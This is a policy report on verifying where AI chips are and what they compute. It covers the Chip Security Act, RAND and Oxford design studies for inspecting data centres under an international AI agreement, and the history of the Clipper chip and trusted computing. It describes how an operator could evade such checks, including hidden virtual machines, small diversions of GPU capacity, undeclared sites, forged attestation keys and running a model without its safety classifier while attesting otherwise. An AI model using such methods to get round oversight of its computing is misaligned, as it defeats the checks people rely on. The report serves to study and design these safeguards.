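Foster says NVIDIA's engineers privately disagreed. According to Newsroom America's summary of an interview with MIT Technology Review, he recalled the company's representatives responding to the technical proposals with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA didn't respond to the magazine's request for confirmation. Foster sponsors the bill, so he has an interest in making location checks sound easy. NVIDIA's decision to require its own tracking tool is stronger evidence that they are feasible,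 at least on its newer chips and with cooperative customers.

The industry's stronger objection is commercial. Foreign buyers may distrust a chip that reports its location to an American company, and could turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. Chinese authorities have already questioned the security of NVIDIA's chips, and NVIDIA replied that its chips contain no kill switches or backdoors. In response to concerns about surveillance, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that companies, not the government, would hold the location data and would notify the authorities only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* describes a broader duty to report when an exported chip's location changes, which would send the government more data.

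Other critics say the bill would achieve too little. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a GPU in Singapore could be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. It also argues that tracking chips in real time at scale may not be feasible. The second criticism is weaker because pings don't need continuous tracking, but the first would hold however accurate the location checks were.

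The choice of methods could also weaken the law. Faisal says the bill would allow inventory monitoring instead of location tracking, but CSET found that inventory tools aren't secure enough. If the Commerce Department accepted them, a company could comply by using a method that a smuggler can spoof without extracting a key. CSET recommends that BIS initially accept any method that meets all four criteria.

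### The bill's place in the defence package

Congress passes a defence authorisation bill every year, so sponsors of other bills often try to attach them to it. In early December 2026, the Chip Security Act was one of three chip bills that were being added to the defence bill. One of the others would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, which would probably make smuggling them more profitable.

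On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them. As of 4 December, Congress had not released the final package. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House had called for the government to explore location verification, but it had not publicly backed the bill.

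## Design studies for verifying an international AI agreement

A government can use location checks to learn where the chips on its list are. An agreement between states to limit AI would also have to cover chips that a state keeps off the list. That state may own the data centres, so its engineers can open any server, and it may have influence over the company that makes the chips. No such agreement exists yet, so the evidence on whether inspectors could verify one comes from design studies and a few early prototypes.

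In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed that inspectors rerun random segments of a declared training run to see whether they get roughly the same result, and that they track AI chips from the factory onwards. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher, 2024), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), surveys ways to verify three example policy goals. The 2025 version focuses on limits on training compute. Researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough to work out the ideal rule, which might require a developer to convince other countries that its system is safe, but inspectors can at least try to count the operations used in training.

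### Accuracy, rule-following and completeness

Most of these designs start with declarations, in which a state or company reports what its AI chips have been doing. It might declare that a server ran model M on a batch of requests at a certain time, with hashes in place of the secret data. Gloria Z divides the inspectors' job into three parts: checking that each declaration is accurate, that the declared work follows the rules, and that the declarations together cover all the computing.

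Attestation helps with accuracy because a quote can include hashes of the model, its inputs and its outputs. It also helps with rule-following because inspectors can review the measured software.

Attestation hardly helps with completeness. The host can start a second CVM, with a different model and no classifier, and never show inspectors its quote. The first CVM can't report the second because the hardware isolates them from each other, and this same isolation protects users' prompts and the developer's weights.

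A chip that recorded everything it ran could fill this gap. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, outlines one such chip. It would accept only firmware that signs a record of each job, and a secure counter would reveal whether anyone had swapped the firmware. But the record would be only as trustworthy as the chip, and the state under inspection would have unlimited time to attack the chip.

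### How little computing a violation needs

Gloria Z gives the example of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10^15 operations a second. If the operator secretly diverts 1% of that capacity, the hidden work runs at

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.01 = 10^17 operations per second.

In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, this adds up to 8.6 × 10^23 operations, just short of 10^24, the strict limit on training in a treaty proposed by MIRI researchers. At the peak rate, the hidden run would reach the limit after 116 days, but it might take two or three times as long because real programs use GPUs at well below that rate. To be sure that nobody could reach the limit within a year even at the peak rate, inspectors would have to account for 99.7% of the data centre's capacity.

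A higher limit on training would make verification much easier, because undeclared GPUs would take longer to reach it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements or ways to verify them. Four set strict limits on training, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The table shows how long undeclared GPUs would take to reach the lowest and highest of these limits at the peak rate in Gloria Z's example.

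| Undeclared GPUs | Time to reach 10^24 | Time to reach 10^27 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (1% of 10,000) | 116 days | 317 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 116 days |

With a limit of 10^27, inspectors could ignore a 1% gap in one data centre. But Koopmanschap and Barten expect any limit would have to fall over time, because better algorithms need less computing to produce the same dangerous abilities. An agreement that inspectors can verify at signing could therefore become impossible to verify later.

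### Looking for hidden work in a known data centre

Inspectors could combine several kinds of evidence to account for a data centre's capacity. Rerunning a random sample of jobs would test whether the declared results are genuine, and it could also expose padded usage figures. For example, an operator who wanted 100 spare GPU-hours could declare 10,000 GPU-hours for a job that used 9,900. Inspectors who reran the job would find that it used less time than declared, but they would struggle to tell such a small difference from ordinary variation in speed.

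Memory challenges test what a GPU has in its memory. Inspectors ask for a quick calculation on a random part of the model that the GPU is supposed to be running. An H100 can read a gigabyte from its own memory in about 0.3 milliseconds, but fetching it from the main processor takes about 16 milliseconds, so a late answer suggests that the model wasn't loaded. The test wouldn't catch an operator who used the declared model to answer undeclared requests.

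Power meters could reveal undeclared work. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, so a hidden job on 1% of them would use about 100 kilowatts. Baker and colleagues also propose looking for declared jobs that run unusually slowly and for unexpected patterns in the readings. They acknowledge that such estimates have wide margins of error. Narrowing the margins might require making and installing millions of sensors, one on every chip.

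Sealed network taps, which inspectors could check for tampering, would copy a random sample of the data passing between chips. Inspectors would then compare the sample with the declared work. Taps between racks would miss a job that stayed inside one rack, and NVIDIA's newest racks hold 72 GPUs. To tap every link, companies would have to redesign proprietary hardware, some of which comes in the same package as the AI chips.

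Some of these checks conflict with security. Developers encrypt the links between chips to protect their weights, but a tap is useful only if the traffic is unencrypted or the owner shares the key. Counters inside a chip could show inspectors how much work it has done, but Gloria Z notes that the CounterSEVeillance attacks used such counters to extract secrets from protected machines. Baker and colleagues point out that good computer security could also make it harder for intelligence agencies to discover violations by hacking.

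### Computers that both sides can trust

Inspectors need the secret model and data to rerun a job. Zero-knowledge proofs would remove this need, but they still take far more computing than the job itself.

Baker and colleagues propose a small "trusted cluster", with control divided between the two sides. The inspecting side supplies, guards and operates the computers, so it can trust the results. The inspected side controls the building around them and everything that leaves it, so it can limit the output to a "pass" or "fail". The inspected side would search the operators for storage devices on their way out and might have to shield the room against radio signals. Each side can then protect what it cares about most without both having to rely on the same chip.

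Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative study, suggest a neutral data centre that the parties build, maintain and guard together. It would work as follows:

1. While a state's data centre runs a job, hardware there produces hashes of the code, model and data. The inspectors receive only the hashes.
2. The state later sends the encrypted files to the neutral data centre, where computers confirm that they match the hashes.
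3. The inspectors' tests, which can also be secret, run on the files.
4. Only the test results leave.

The hashes could come from the confidential computing features of existing AI chips, or from new hardware in the network. The parties could also use both. Because the two methods have different roots of trust, a cheating state would then have to defeat both. Harack and colleagues think that engineers might develop and install separate verification devices within months, while new features on AI chips would take years to spread. They add that it is still unclear how difficult the network version would be, how much it would cost and how long it would take.

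Harack and colleagues consider rules on data-centre computing unverifiable with what is available now, but expect that a few years of serious effort could make them verifiable. This is compatible with Ansari's view, which emphasises that treaty proposals depend on chip meters, proofs of training and other mechanisms that don't yet exist at the standard governments would need.

### RAND's six layers

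Baker and colleagues drew on existing research and 18 expert interviews to design six layers of verification. In principle, each layer could verify the whole agreement by itself, so inspectors would still have some evidence if other layers failed.

| Layer | What it observes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Code and data inside the chip | Inspectors may distrust the maker, and insecure chips may need replacing |
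| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power and other sensors, with recomputation | Physical signs of work and whether declared results are reproducible | Small violations can hide in the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees choose to report | A violation may involve only a few loyal people |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between employees' accounts | Some people lie well |
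| National intelligence | Whatever agencies can discover | Other countries may be unable to check the evidence |

The first layer could give the most precise evidence, but Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough for it. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Taps and sensors could be added to some existing machines, so inspectors wouldn't have to wait for replacements.

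The layers that rely on people need the least new technology. Hundreds of people typically contribute to a leading AI model, but a small violation could involve far fewer. If each person who knew about a violation had an independent 2% chance of reporting it within a year, the chance that at least one would report it is 64% with 50 people but only 10% with five. Baker and colleagues warn that AI could reduce the number of people involved by automating more of the work. People could also expose attempts to defeat the technical layers, because a state would need engineers to tamper with chips or find flaws in them.

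### Data centres that nobody has declared

Attestation can't find a data centre that inspectors don't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten consider finding such data centres the part of verification most likely to fail as limits on training become lower.

A site with 10,000 H100s needs a cooling plant that is noticeably large for its building. In one test, a program that identifies data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. MIRI's proposed treaty would start monitoring at 16 H100s, far too few to identify in satellite images.

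Ownership records help with verification but aren't enough. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. The two researchers can't rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a state actively hides its data centres.

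Tracking new chips is easier because few companies can make them. TSMC fabricates almost all advanced AI processors, and three companies make the fast memory they need. If inspectors followed every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, they would only have to search for chips made before the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten limit their analysis to specialised AI chips, so it does not cover a state that trained models on large numbers of gaming GPUs.

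### Why a rival would not accept one country's keys

Suppose the United States and China agree to limit AI training and to check each other's data centres by attestation. AMD, Intel and NVIDIA are American, so China might suspect the US government of persuading one of them to certify an extra attestation key, which would let an American data centre forge quotes without attacking any hardware. The United States would have the same worry about China's Huawei.

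Inspectors could check chips for secret alterations by removing one layer at a time and scanning each with an electron microscope, as engineers already do. This destroys the chip, and a modern one can have up to 100 layers, so Baker and colleagues suggest tearing down a random sample. If 1% of the chips were altered, inspectors would need to examine about 300 to have a 95% chance of picking at least one altered chip. At $30,000 each, those chips would cost $9 million. If only 100 chips in a million were altered, inspectors would need about 30,000, worth $900 million. A teardown also can't show whether the manufacturer kept a copy of a secret key.

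A physically unclonable function, which Gloria Z mentions, is one way to avoid relying on the manufacturer's keys. It derives a key from tiny random manufacturing differences in the chip, so nobody has to generate the key and put it there. Both countries could then record the matching public key when they first inspected the chip. They would also have to end the designer's usual ability to sign firmware updates, which Baker and colleagues propose doing by revoking the designer's signing key.

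RAND and Oxford consider a separate device, such as a network tap, a more promising place for the root of trust. Such a device doesn't need the latest manufacturing technology, so the two sides could make it together in an older type of factory. Baker and colleagues want every party to use the same simple, open design. The inspected side would scan the devices for hidden transmitters and tear down a random sample, while the inspecting side would check for changes that could falsify the readings.

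Open-source designs for roots of trust already exist, including OpenTitan, a security chip, and Caliptra, a security block that companies can build into larger data-centre chips. Gloria Z points to Chromebooks as evidence that open designs can reach commercial products. But a published design doesn't show that a factory followed it, and Baker and colleagues warn that the open block could be a decoy with no real control over the rest of the chip. Inspectors would have to check both what the block contained and how it was connected to the rest of the chip.

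### Nuclear information barriers

Arms-control scientists have faced a similar problem with nuclear warheads. An inspector wants to confirm that a container holds a real warhead, but a detailed radiation measurement would reveal secrets of the warhead's design. A device called an information barrier takes the measurement, compares it with an agreed standard, and shows only a green or red light. An attested audit similarly tests a secret model and publishes only a score.

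Both sides have to trust the device. The host fears that it will record the measurement, and the inspector fears that the host has rigged it to show a passing result. The host may also refuse to let the inspector take the device away after it has been near a warhead. One solution is to build several identical devices and let the inspector choose at random which one to use and which to take apart.

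The United States and Russia worked on information barriers with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) from 1996 to 2002, and Britain and Norway later developed one together. In 2019 Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser described a version built around a 1970s processor. The processor's designers were unlikely to have planned a backdoor for warhead inspections decades later, and the chip has only a few thousand transistors to examine, compared with about 80 billion in an H100. A processor that simple couldn't run a large language model, but a small, easily inspected device might be able to hash samples of network traffic.

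Despite this work, no treaty has used an information barrier to confirm warheads. Technical progress may therefore not be enough without political agreement. Nuclear inspectors also have radioactive material to look for, while a model is a file that anyone with access can copy. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines the International Atomic Energy Agency's methods one by one as possible guides for AI. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies.

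### The first prototypes

In July 2026, staff at leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing AI development. They said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026).

Some of those tools are now in development. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot that combines network taps with the recomputation method DiFR on a rack of NVIDIA H200s. Its article *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* also describes a project by the start-up Lucid Computing, which has fitted racks of H100 servers with monitoring equipment. A government-funded team controls the test plan, tries to defeat the equipment and publishes the results, including failures.

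Lucid's project should provide better evidence than a demonstration run by the designers, because its attackers are independent. Amodo gives no results for either project. Success on a few racks would not show whether inspectors could find a 1% diversion among 10,000 GPUs.

Baker and colleagues found little funding when they surveyed the field. They counted $4.1 million in grants for flexHEG research in 2024 and reported that one funder expected to spend another $2 million to $10 million on hardware mechanisms from 2025.

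### How far the US–China talks have gone

The United States and China held talks on AI in September 2026, even as President Trump publicly rejected guardrails (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). After a summit that month, the White House announced a continuing dialogue and a communication channel for serious AI incidents. It was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

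Trump and President Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI, and that the United States had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

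Neither government announced a verification scheme. The military commitment would be especially hard to check, because inspectors would need to see how each country's armed forces make decisions. Harack and colleagues expect that states could verify rules on AI-enabled weapons only to a limited extent, even after five years of serious work.

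## The trusted computing disputes as a historical precedent

Using chips to verify an agreement would require chip owners to accept hardware that reports on them to someone else. From 1993 to about 2005, the US government and the computer industry tried several times to get the public to adopt hardware with similar powers. The Clipper chip and Intel's processor serial number both failed. The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) survived, although for years hardly anyone used it for the purpose that worried its critics.

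### The Clipper chip

The Clipper chip encrypted phone calls, but the US government would be able to obtain every chip's key. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) presented it as a voluntary programme. Two separate organisations would each hold half of each chip's key. Investigators with legal authority for a wiretap could request both halves and combine them with XOR, as in the scheme for splitting a key between a developer and an auditor.

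Blaze (2011), who worked at AT&T at the time, recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* how the US government won AT&T's support for Clipper. US law treated encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence to export it. The government offered to let them export strong encryption if they used Clipper. AT&T had announced a phone encryption device with ordinary encryption in 1992. The government persuaded it to switch the device to Clipper and promised to buy a large number, with one plan calling for 9,000 at about $1,000 each. No other company produced a full Clipper product.

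Critics asked why criminals would use encryption that the government had said it could read, and they worried that the programme wouldn't stay voluntary. The White House called possible legal limits on other encryption a "fundamental policy question" and left it open. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) obtained FBI documents under freedom of information law and describes them in *Efforts to Ban Encryption in the 1990s*. They show that the Bureau believed Clipper-type encryption had to become mandatory.

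In 1994 Blaze found a design flaw that let a device use Clipper's encryption while making the government's copy of the key useless. The chip was defunct by 1996, according to Crypto Museum's *Clipper Chip*. The government was the only major customer for AT&T's Clipper phone device, and *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)* reports that most of the units it bought sat unopened for over ten years.

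Historians disagree about why the policy failed. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* lists four explanations: growing public knowledge of cryptography, court challenges, conflict with Congress, and companies' fear of losing foreign sales. It adds that earlier studies did little to determine how much each mattered.

### From a serial number to Palladium

In January 1999 Intel announced that its Pentium III processors would carry a unique serial number that software could read. Privacy groups called for a boycott because websites could use the number to track people across the internet. Intel offered a way to turn the number off, and later dropped it from new processors.

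The same year, Intel, Microsoft, IBM and other companies founded the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance (TCPA), later renamed the Trusted Computing Group, which designed the TPM. In 2002 Microsoft announced Palladium, a plan to run sensitive programs in isolated memory on new hardware. EPIC compared the machine identifiers in Palladium to Intel's serial number.

In *'Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* (2003), Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, called Intel's serial number a first step towards putting the TPM's functions in the main processor. He suggested that the public reaction to it had led Intel to seek "safety in numbers" through the alliance.

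### Who would control the computer

Anderson argued mainly that trusted computing would transfer control of a PC from its owner to whoever wrote its software. For example, a law firm that had received protected documents from 1,000 clients would need each client's permission to convert the files before it could switch to a competing word processor. The firm would probably stay with its current supplier, which could then raise its prices. Governments could also use the same controls, since a court could order a software company to delete a document from every computer.

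The alliance's members replied that owners could turn the TPM off. Anderson answered that owners who did so would lose the keys to their own files, and predicted that by 2008 the consequences of turning it off might be "simply intolerable".

Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, called trusted computing "treacherous computing". His essay *Can You Trust Your Computer?* gives the example of an employee who receives an email ordering the destruction of audit documents. The employee could normally send the email to a reporter, but if it were protected, the reporter's computer would refuse to open it. Stallman contrasts this with ordinary encrypted email, which the recipient can decrypt and then copy or forward.

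### Schoen's proposal for an owner override

Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) accepted much more of the design. Schoen (2003), in *Trusted Computing*, found real security benefits in all four of its main features:

- isolated memory;
- a protected path from the keyboard to a program and back to the screen;
- sealed storage, which lets only the right program on the right machine decrypt a file;
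- remote attestation.

Schoen objected only to how attestation worked. It let an owner detect that a virus had altered a program, but it also let a bank or website detect that the owner had altered one. Some banks at the time required Microsoft's browser, and customers who preferred another one set it to identify itself as Microsoft's, a workaround that attestation would block. Attestation therefore helps owners if the party checking the machine shares their interests, and harms them if that party wants to restrict their choice of software.

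Schoen proposed an "owner override", which would let an owner who was physically at the computer make it sign an attestation describing any software the owner chose. A virus couldn't do this, so attestation would still detect changes that the owner didn't know about. Companies could still check employees' computers, because the company would be the owner. But Schoen acknowledged that the override would make it impossible to trust a remote computer while distrusting its owner, which ruled out using attestation to stop cheating in online games.

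Schoen reported in *Give TCPA an Owner Override* that the companies had so far resisted owner override, and the industry didn't adopt it. Stanford CIS (2003) discussed a legal alternative that would keep attestations accurate but forbid companies from misusing them. But a company can easily present an anti-competitive restriction as a security measure, which makes such a rule difficult.

### How IBM and Microsoft replied

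David Safford of IBM accused Anderson and other critics of confusing the TPM with Palladium and with copy protection. In *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA* (2002), he pointed out that the chip only responds to requests and can't stop a program from running. Its main purpose was to protect users' own keys from viruses. Safford also thought copy protection was "stupid", but he thought rejecting the TPM because of it would be like banning encryption because terrorists use it.

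Safford's best evidence was that the chip's designers hadn't tried to make it resist attacks by its owner, as copy protection would require. Chip vendors now say much the same about physical attacks on their TEEs. IBM also hadn't recorded the keys it would need to vouch for its chips to third parties, because no customer had asked it to. IBM's TPMs therefore couldn't yet support the attestation that Schoen feared.

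Peter Biddle, who had worked on Palladium since 1997, made a similar case for Microsoft on a mailing list. Biddle (2002) wrote that Palladium would run any program the user chose, and that outsiders could inspect all the software its security depended on. A service could check the program it was talking to but couldn't find out what else was running. Microsoft also planned to ship Palladium switched off, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Palladium* (2003).

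These replies corrected errors but did little to answer Schoen's argument about pressure. An owner who is free to refuse attestation may still have to accept it to use a bank's website. Schoen made the same criticism of Intel's draft policy on owner choice in *EFF Comments on LT Policy on Owner/User Choice and Control 0.8* (2003), which argued that good practices couldn't prevent abuse even if owners had to opt in.

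### Proving that a chip is genuine without identifying it

The industry did more to address privacy. A TPM must prove it is genuine, but if it always uses the same key, websites can recognise it as they could have recognised Intel's serial number. In *Better Privacy for Trusted Computing Platforms*, Camenisch explains why the obvious solutions are inadequate. If every TPM shared one key, anyone who extracted it from a single chip could imitate all the others. The alliance's first design instead had an outside organisation check each chip's identity and certify a temporary key for it. That organisation would have to take part in every transaction, and could tell a website which chip it was dealing with.

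The Trusted Computing Group then adopted direct anonymous attestation:

1. The TPM picks a secret number f. An issuer, such as the manufacturer, confirms that the TPM is genuine and signs f without seeing it.
2. When a website asks for proof, the TPM uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that it has a signed secret number, without revealing the number or the signature.
3. The TPM also sends N = ζ^f, calculated modulo a large prime. The base ζ can depend on the website's name.

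Suppose f is 6 and the prime is only 23. A website whose base is 2 receives 2^6 = 64, or 18 modulo 23. A website whose base is 3 receives 3^6 = 729, or 16. The first website receives 18 on every visit, so it can link the visits. With numbers of realistic size, the two websites couldn't work out f, so they couldn't establish that they had the same visitor. If someone extracts f from the chip and publishes it, each website can calculate the matching N and block it.

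The scheme was difficult to put into practice. In *One TPM to Bind Them All*, Camenisch, Chen and colleagues found severe shortcomings in the TPM 2.0 standard's support for the scheme, and errors in the published proofs of the scheme's security.

Anonymity also addresses only one of the complaints about attestation. A website can still reject an anonymous computer for running the wrong browser. For AI servers, anonymity would often be a disadvantage, because key servers and location checks both have to identify the specific chip.

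### How attestation returned

TPMs spread widely, mainly for local uses. Windows uses them to protect the keys for its BitLocker disk encryption, and Windows 11 officially requires one. In 2015 Stallman concluded that the TPM had been a "total failure" as a platform for enforcing copy protection and that the existing chips weren't dangerous. In 2022 he withdrew that reassurance because TPM 2.0 did support remote attestation.

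By then, attestation was common on phones. Google's Play Integrity service lets an app check whether a phone runs an approved version of Android. Stallman reports that some banking apps will not run on GrapheneOS, a modified version of Android. This closely matches Schoen's example of a bank that requires particular software, except that the customer can no longer pretend to be using it.

Copy protection and games also came to rely on trusted hardware. PCs needed Intel's SGX to play Ultra HD Blu-ray discs, so when Intel removed SGX from its newer desktop processors, PCs with those processors had no official way to play the discs. The game Valorant requires a TPM on Windows 11 as part of its defence against cheating. An owner override would make such checks useless, though many players welcome them because they suffer from other people's cheating.

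In 2023 Google engineers proposed extending attestation to websites through a system called Web Environment Integrity. A site could request a signed statement that a visitor's browser was running on a genuine, unmodified device. The engineers wanted to help sites detect bots and fraudulent advertising views. To discourage sites from blocking every visitor without a statement, they considered having browsers withhold it in a small share of cases, so that such blocking would also turn away some legitimate visitors.

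Mozilla and other browser makers objected that the proposal threatened the open web, and Google dropped it in November 2023. Google kept a narrower version for media players inside Android apps. Attestation succeeded on phones probably in part because Google controls Android's app services, whereas on the web it would have needed support from competing browsers.

### China's questions about the H20

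AI chips have revived the dispute between governments. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip NVIDIA had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export controls. The regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for location tracking, and claims by American AI experts that NVIDIA already had mature technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely. Its notice gave no technical evidence of a backdoor.

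NVIDIA replied on 5 August with a statement titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." The company denied that its chips contained any of these and urged policymakers not to require them. It cited the Clipper chip as a warning that built-in government access creates a weakness others can exploit. It distinguished this access from optional software that the user controls, such as a service for finding a lost phone.

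Anderson had anticipated the diplomatic problem in 2003. At a symposium in Berlin, he imagined a future US president with one button to launch missiles at China and another to turn off all its PCs, and asked which the Chinese would fear more. China's regulator questioned the H20 because of proposals in Washington, without proof that such a button existed. This suggests that even a limited location check could be hard to sell in China.

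### Whether location checks are a new Clipper chip

Some opponents of the Chip Security Act call its location checks "Clipper Chip 2.0". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund answers that Clipper required new hardware, while a software update could add location checks to existing chips. It also says the checks can't read any data and that companies would run them openly, whereas Clipper used a classified algorithm.

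The second point is the strongest, because Clipper existed to give the government access to private conversations, while a ping reveals only a chip's approximate location. The first point is less reassuring, because a company that can add location checks through an update may be able to add other functions in the same way, and the bill wouldn't forbid even a kill switch.

Clipper and location checks are more alike in their incentives than in their technology. In 1993 the US government offered manufacturers easier exports if they added a feature their customers hadn't requested, and supporters of location checks also promise wider exports. Either feature could make foreign buyers distrust American products. However, people who disliked Clipper could use other encryption, while the scale of chip smuggling suggests that many Chinese buyers have no good substitute for NVIDIA's best chips.

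### What an owner override would do to AI safeguards

Schoen's proposal would defeat most of the uses of attestation in AI, because the verifier usually distrusts whoever owns the machine.

| Use | Whose machine is checked | Who checks it | What the owner could do with an override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI service | The AI company's | The user | Read chats while appearing unable to |
| Model on a customer's premises | The customer's | The developer | Obtain the key and copy the weights |
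| Safety audit | The developer's | The auditor | Run a model without its classifier and report that the classifier is on |
| Location check | The chip buyer's | The exporter | Keep a smuggled chip's location secret |

Private AI services reverse the relationship that worried Schoen. A person's phone checks a large company's server, and the company accepts the check because it wants customers. The second use looks much more like copy protection, except that it protects a model instead of a film, and the customer is usually a bank or a government that can negotiate a contract. Audits and location checks treat the hardware's owner as an adversary, but that owner is again a company rather than an individual.

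Households can still be affected indirectly. If every approved server image had to include one company's filter, that company would influence what everyone could ask an AI. The legal alternative to owner override may work better here. A regulator could let a key server reject images that lack a safety classifier, but forbid rejecting a competitor's image that passes the same tests.

Supporters of AI verification also argue that a stolen or secretly trained model could cause far more harm than a copied film. If so, that would justify stronger controls. But Clipper's supporters cited terrorists and drug dealers, and this didn't persuade people to buy the chip.

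### Keys, new uses and willing buyers

The old disputes offer some guidance on who should hold the keys. With Clipper, two organisations chosen by the government could together expose any user's calls. Splitting the key between them didn't satisfy critics who distrusted the government itself. Critics abroad would probably raise the same objection to an AI scheme that splits a key between two agencies of one country.

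Even a local use can depend on an outsider who holds a key. The GNU Project's *Proprietary Insecurity*, a list of complaints about commercial software, says that Windows sends disk-encryption keys to Microsoft and that Microsoft can't refuse to give them to the FBI. The complaint doesn't apply to users who keep their recovery keys elsewhere, but many people never change the default.

Attestation also spread fastest where one company controlled most of the components it required. There was no system for certifying IBM's early TPMs, while Google could both approve versions of Android and run the service that checked them. NVIDIA is closer to Google's position because it certifies its GPUs' keys and publishes the reference values for their firmware. Its newer AI chips therefore largely avoid the practical obstacle that delayed attestation on PCs.

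New uses don't always follow, as the end of Web Environment Integrity shows, but a promise that a feature is optional may not last long. In 2025, NVIDIA defended optional tools that users control. Less than 16 months later, it announced that GPU rental companies outside the United States would have to use its tracking software. That requirement is still far from a kill switch, and NVIDIA was under pressure over smuggling when it announced it.

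The Clipper chip and the TPM differed most clearly in what they gave buyers. Clipper phones cost over $1,000 and gave the government access that most customers didn't want. A TPM came inside the computer and helped protect the data on a stolen laptop. Large institutions also created demand for TPMs, and from 2007 nearly all of the US Department of Defense required them in new PCs. Like the TPM, confidential computing for AI benefits the customer, because companies buy it to protect their own models and data. Usage limits and licences that can stop a chip offer the owner no such benefit, so the TPM's success gives little reason to expect buyers to accept them voluntarily.
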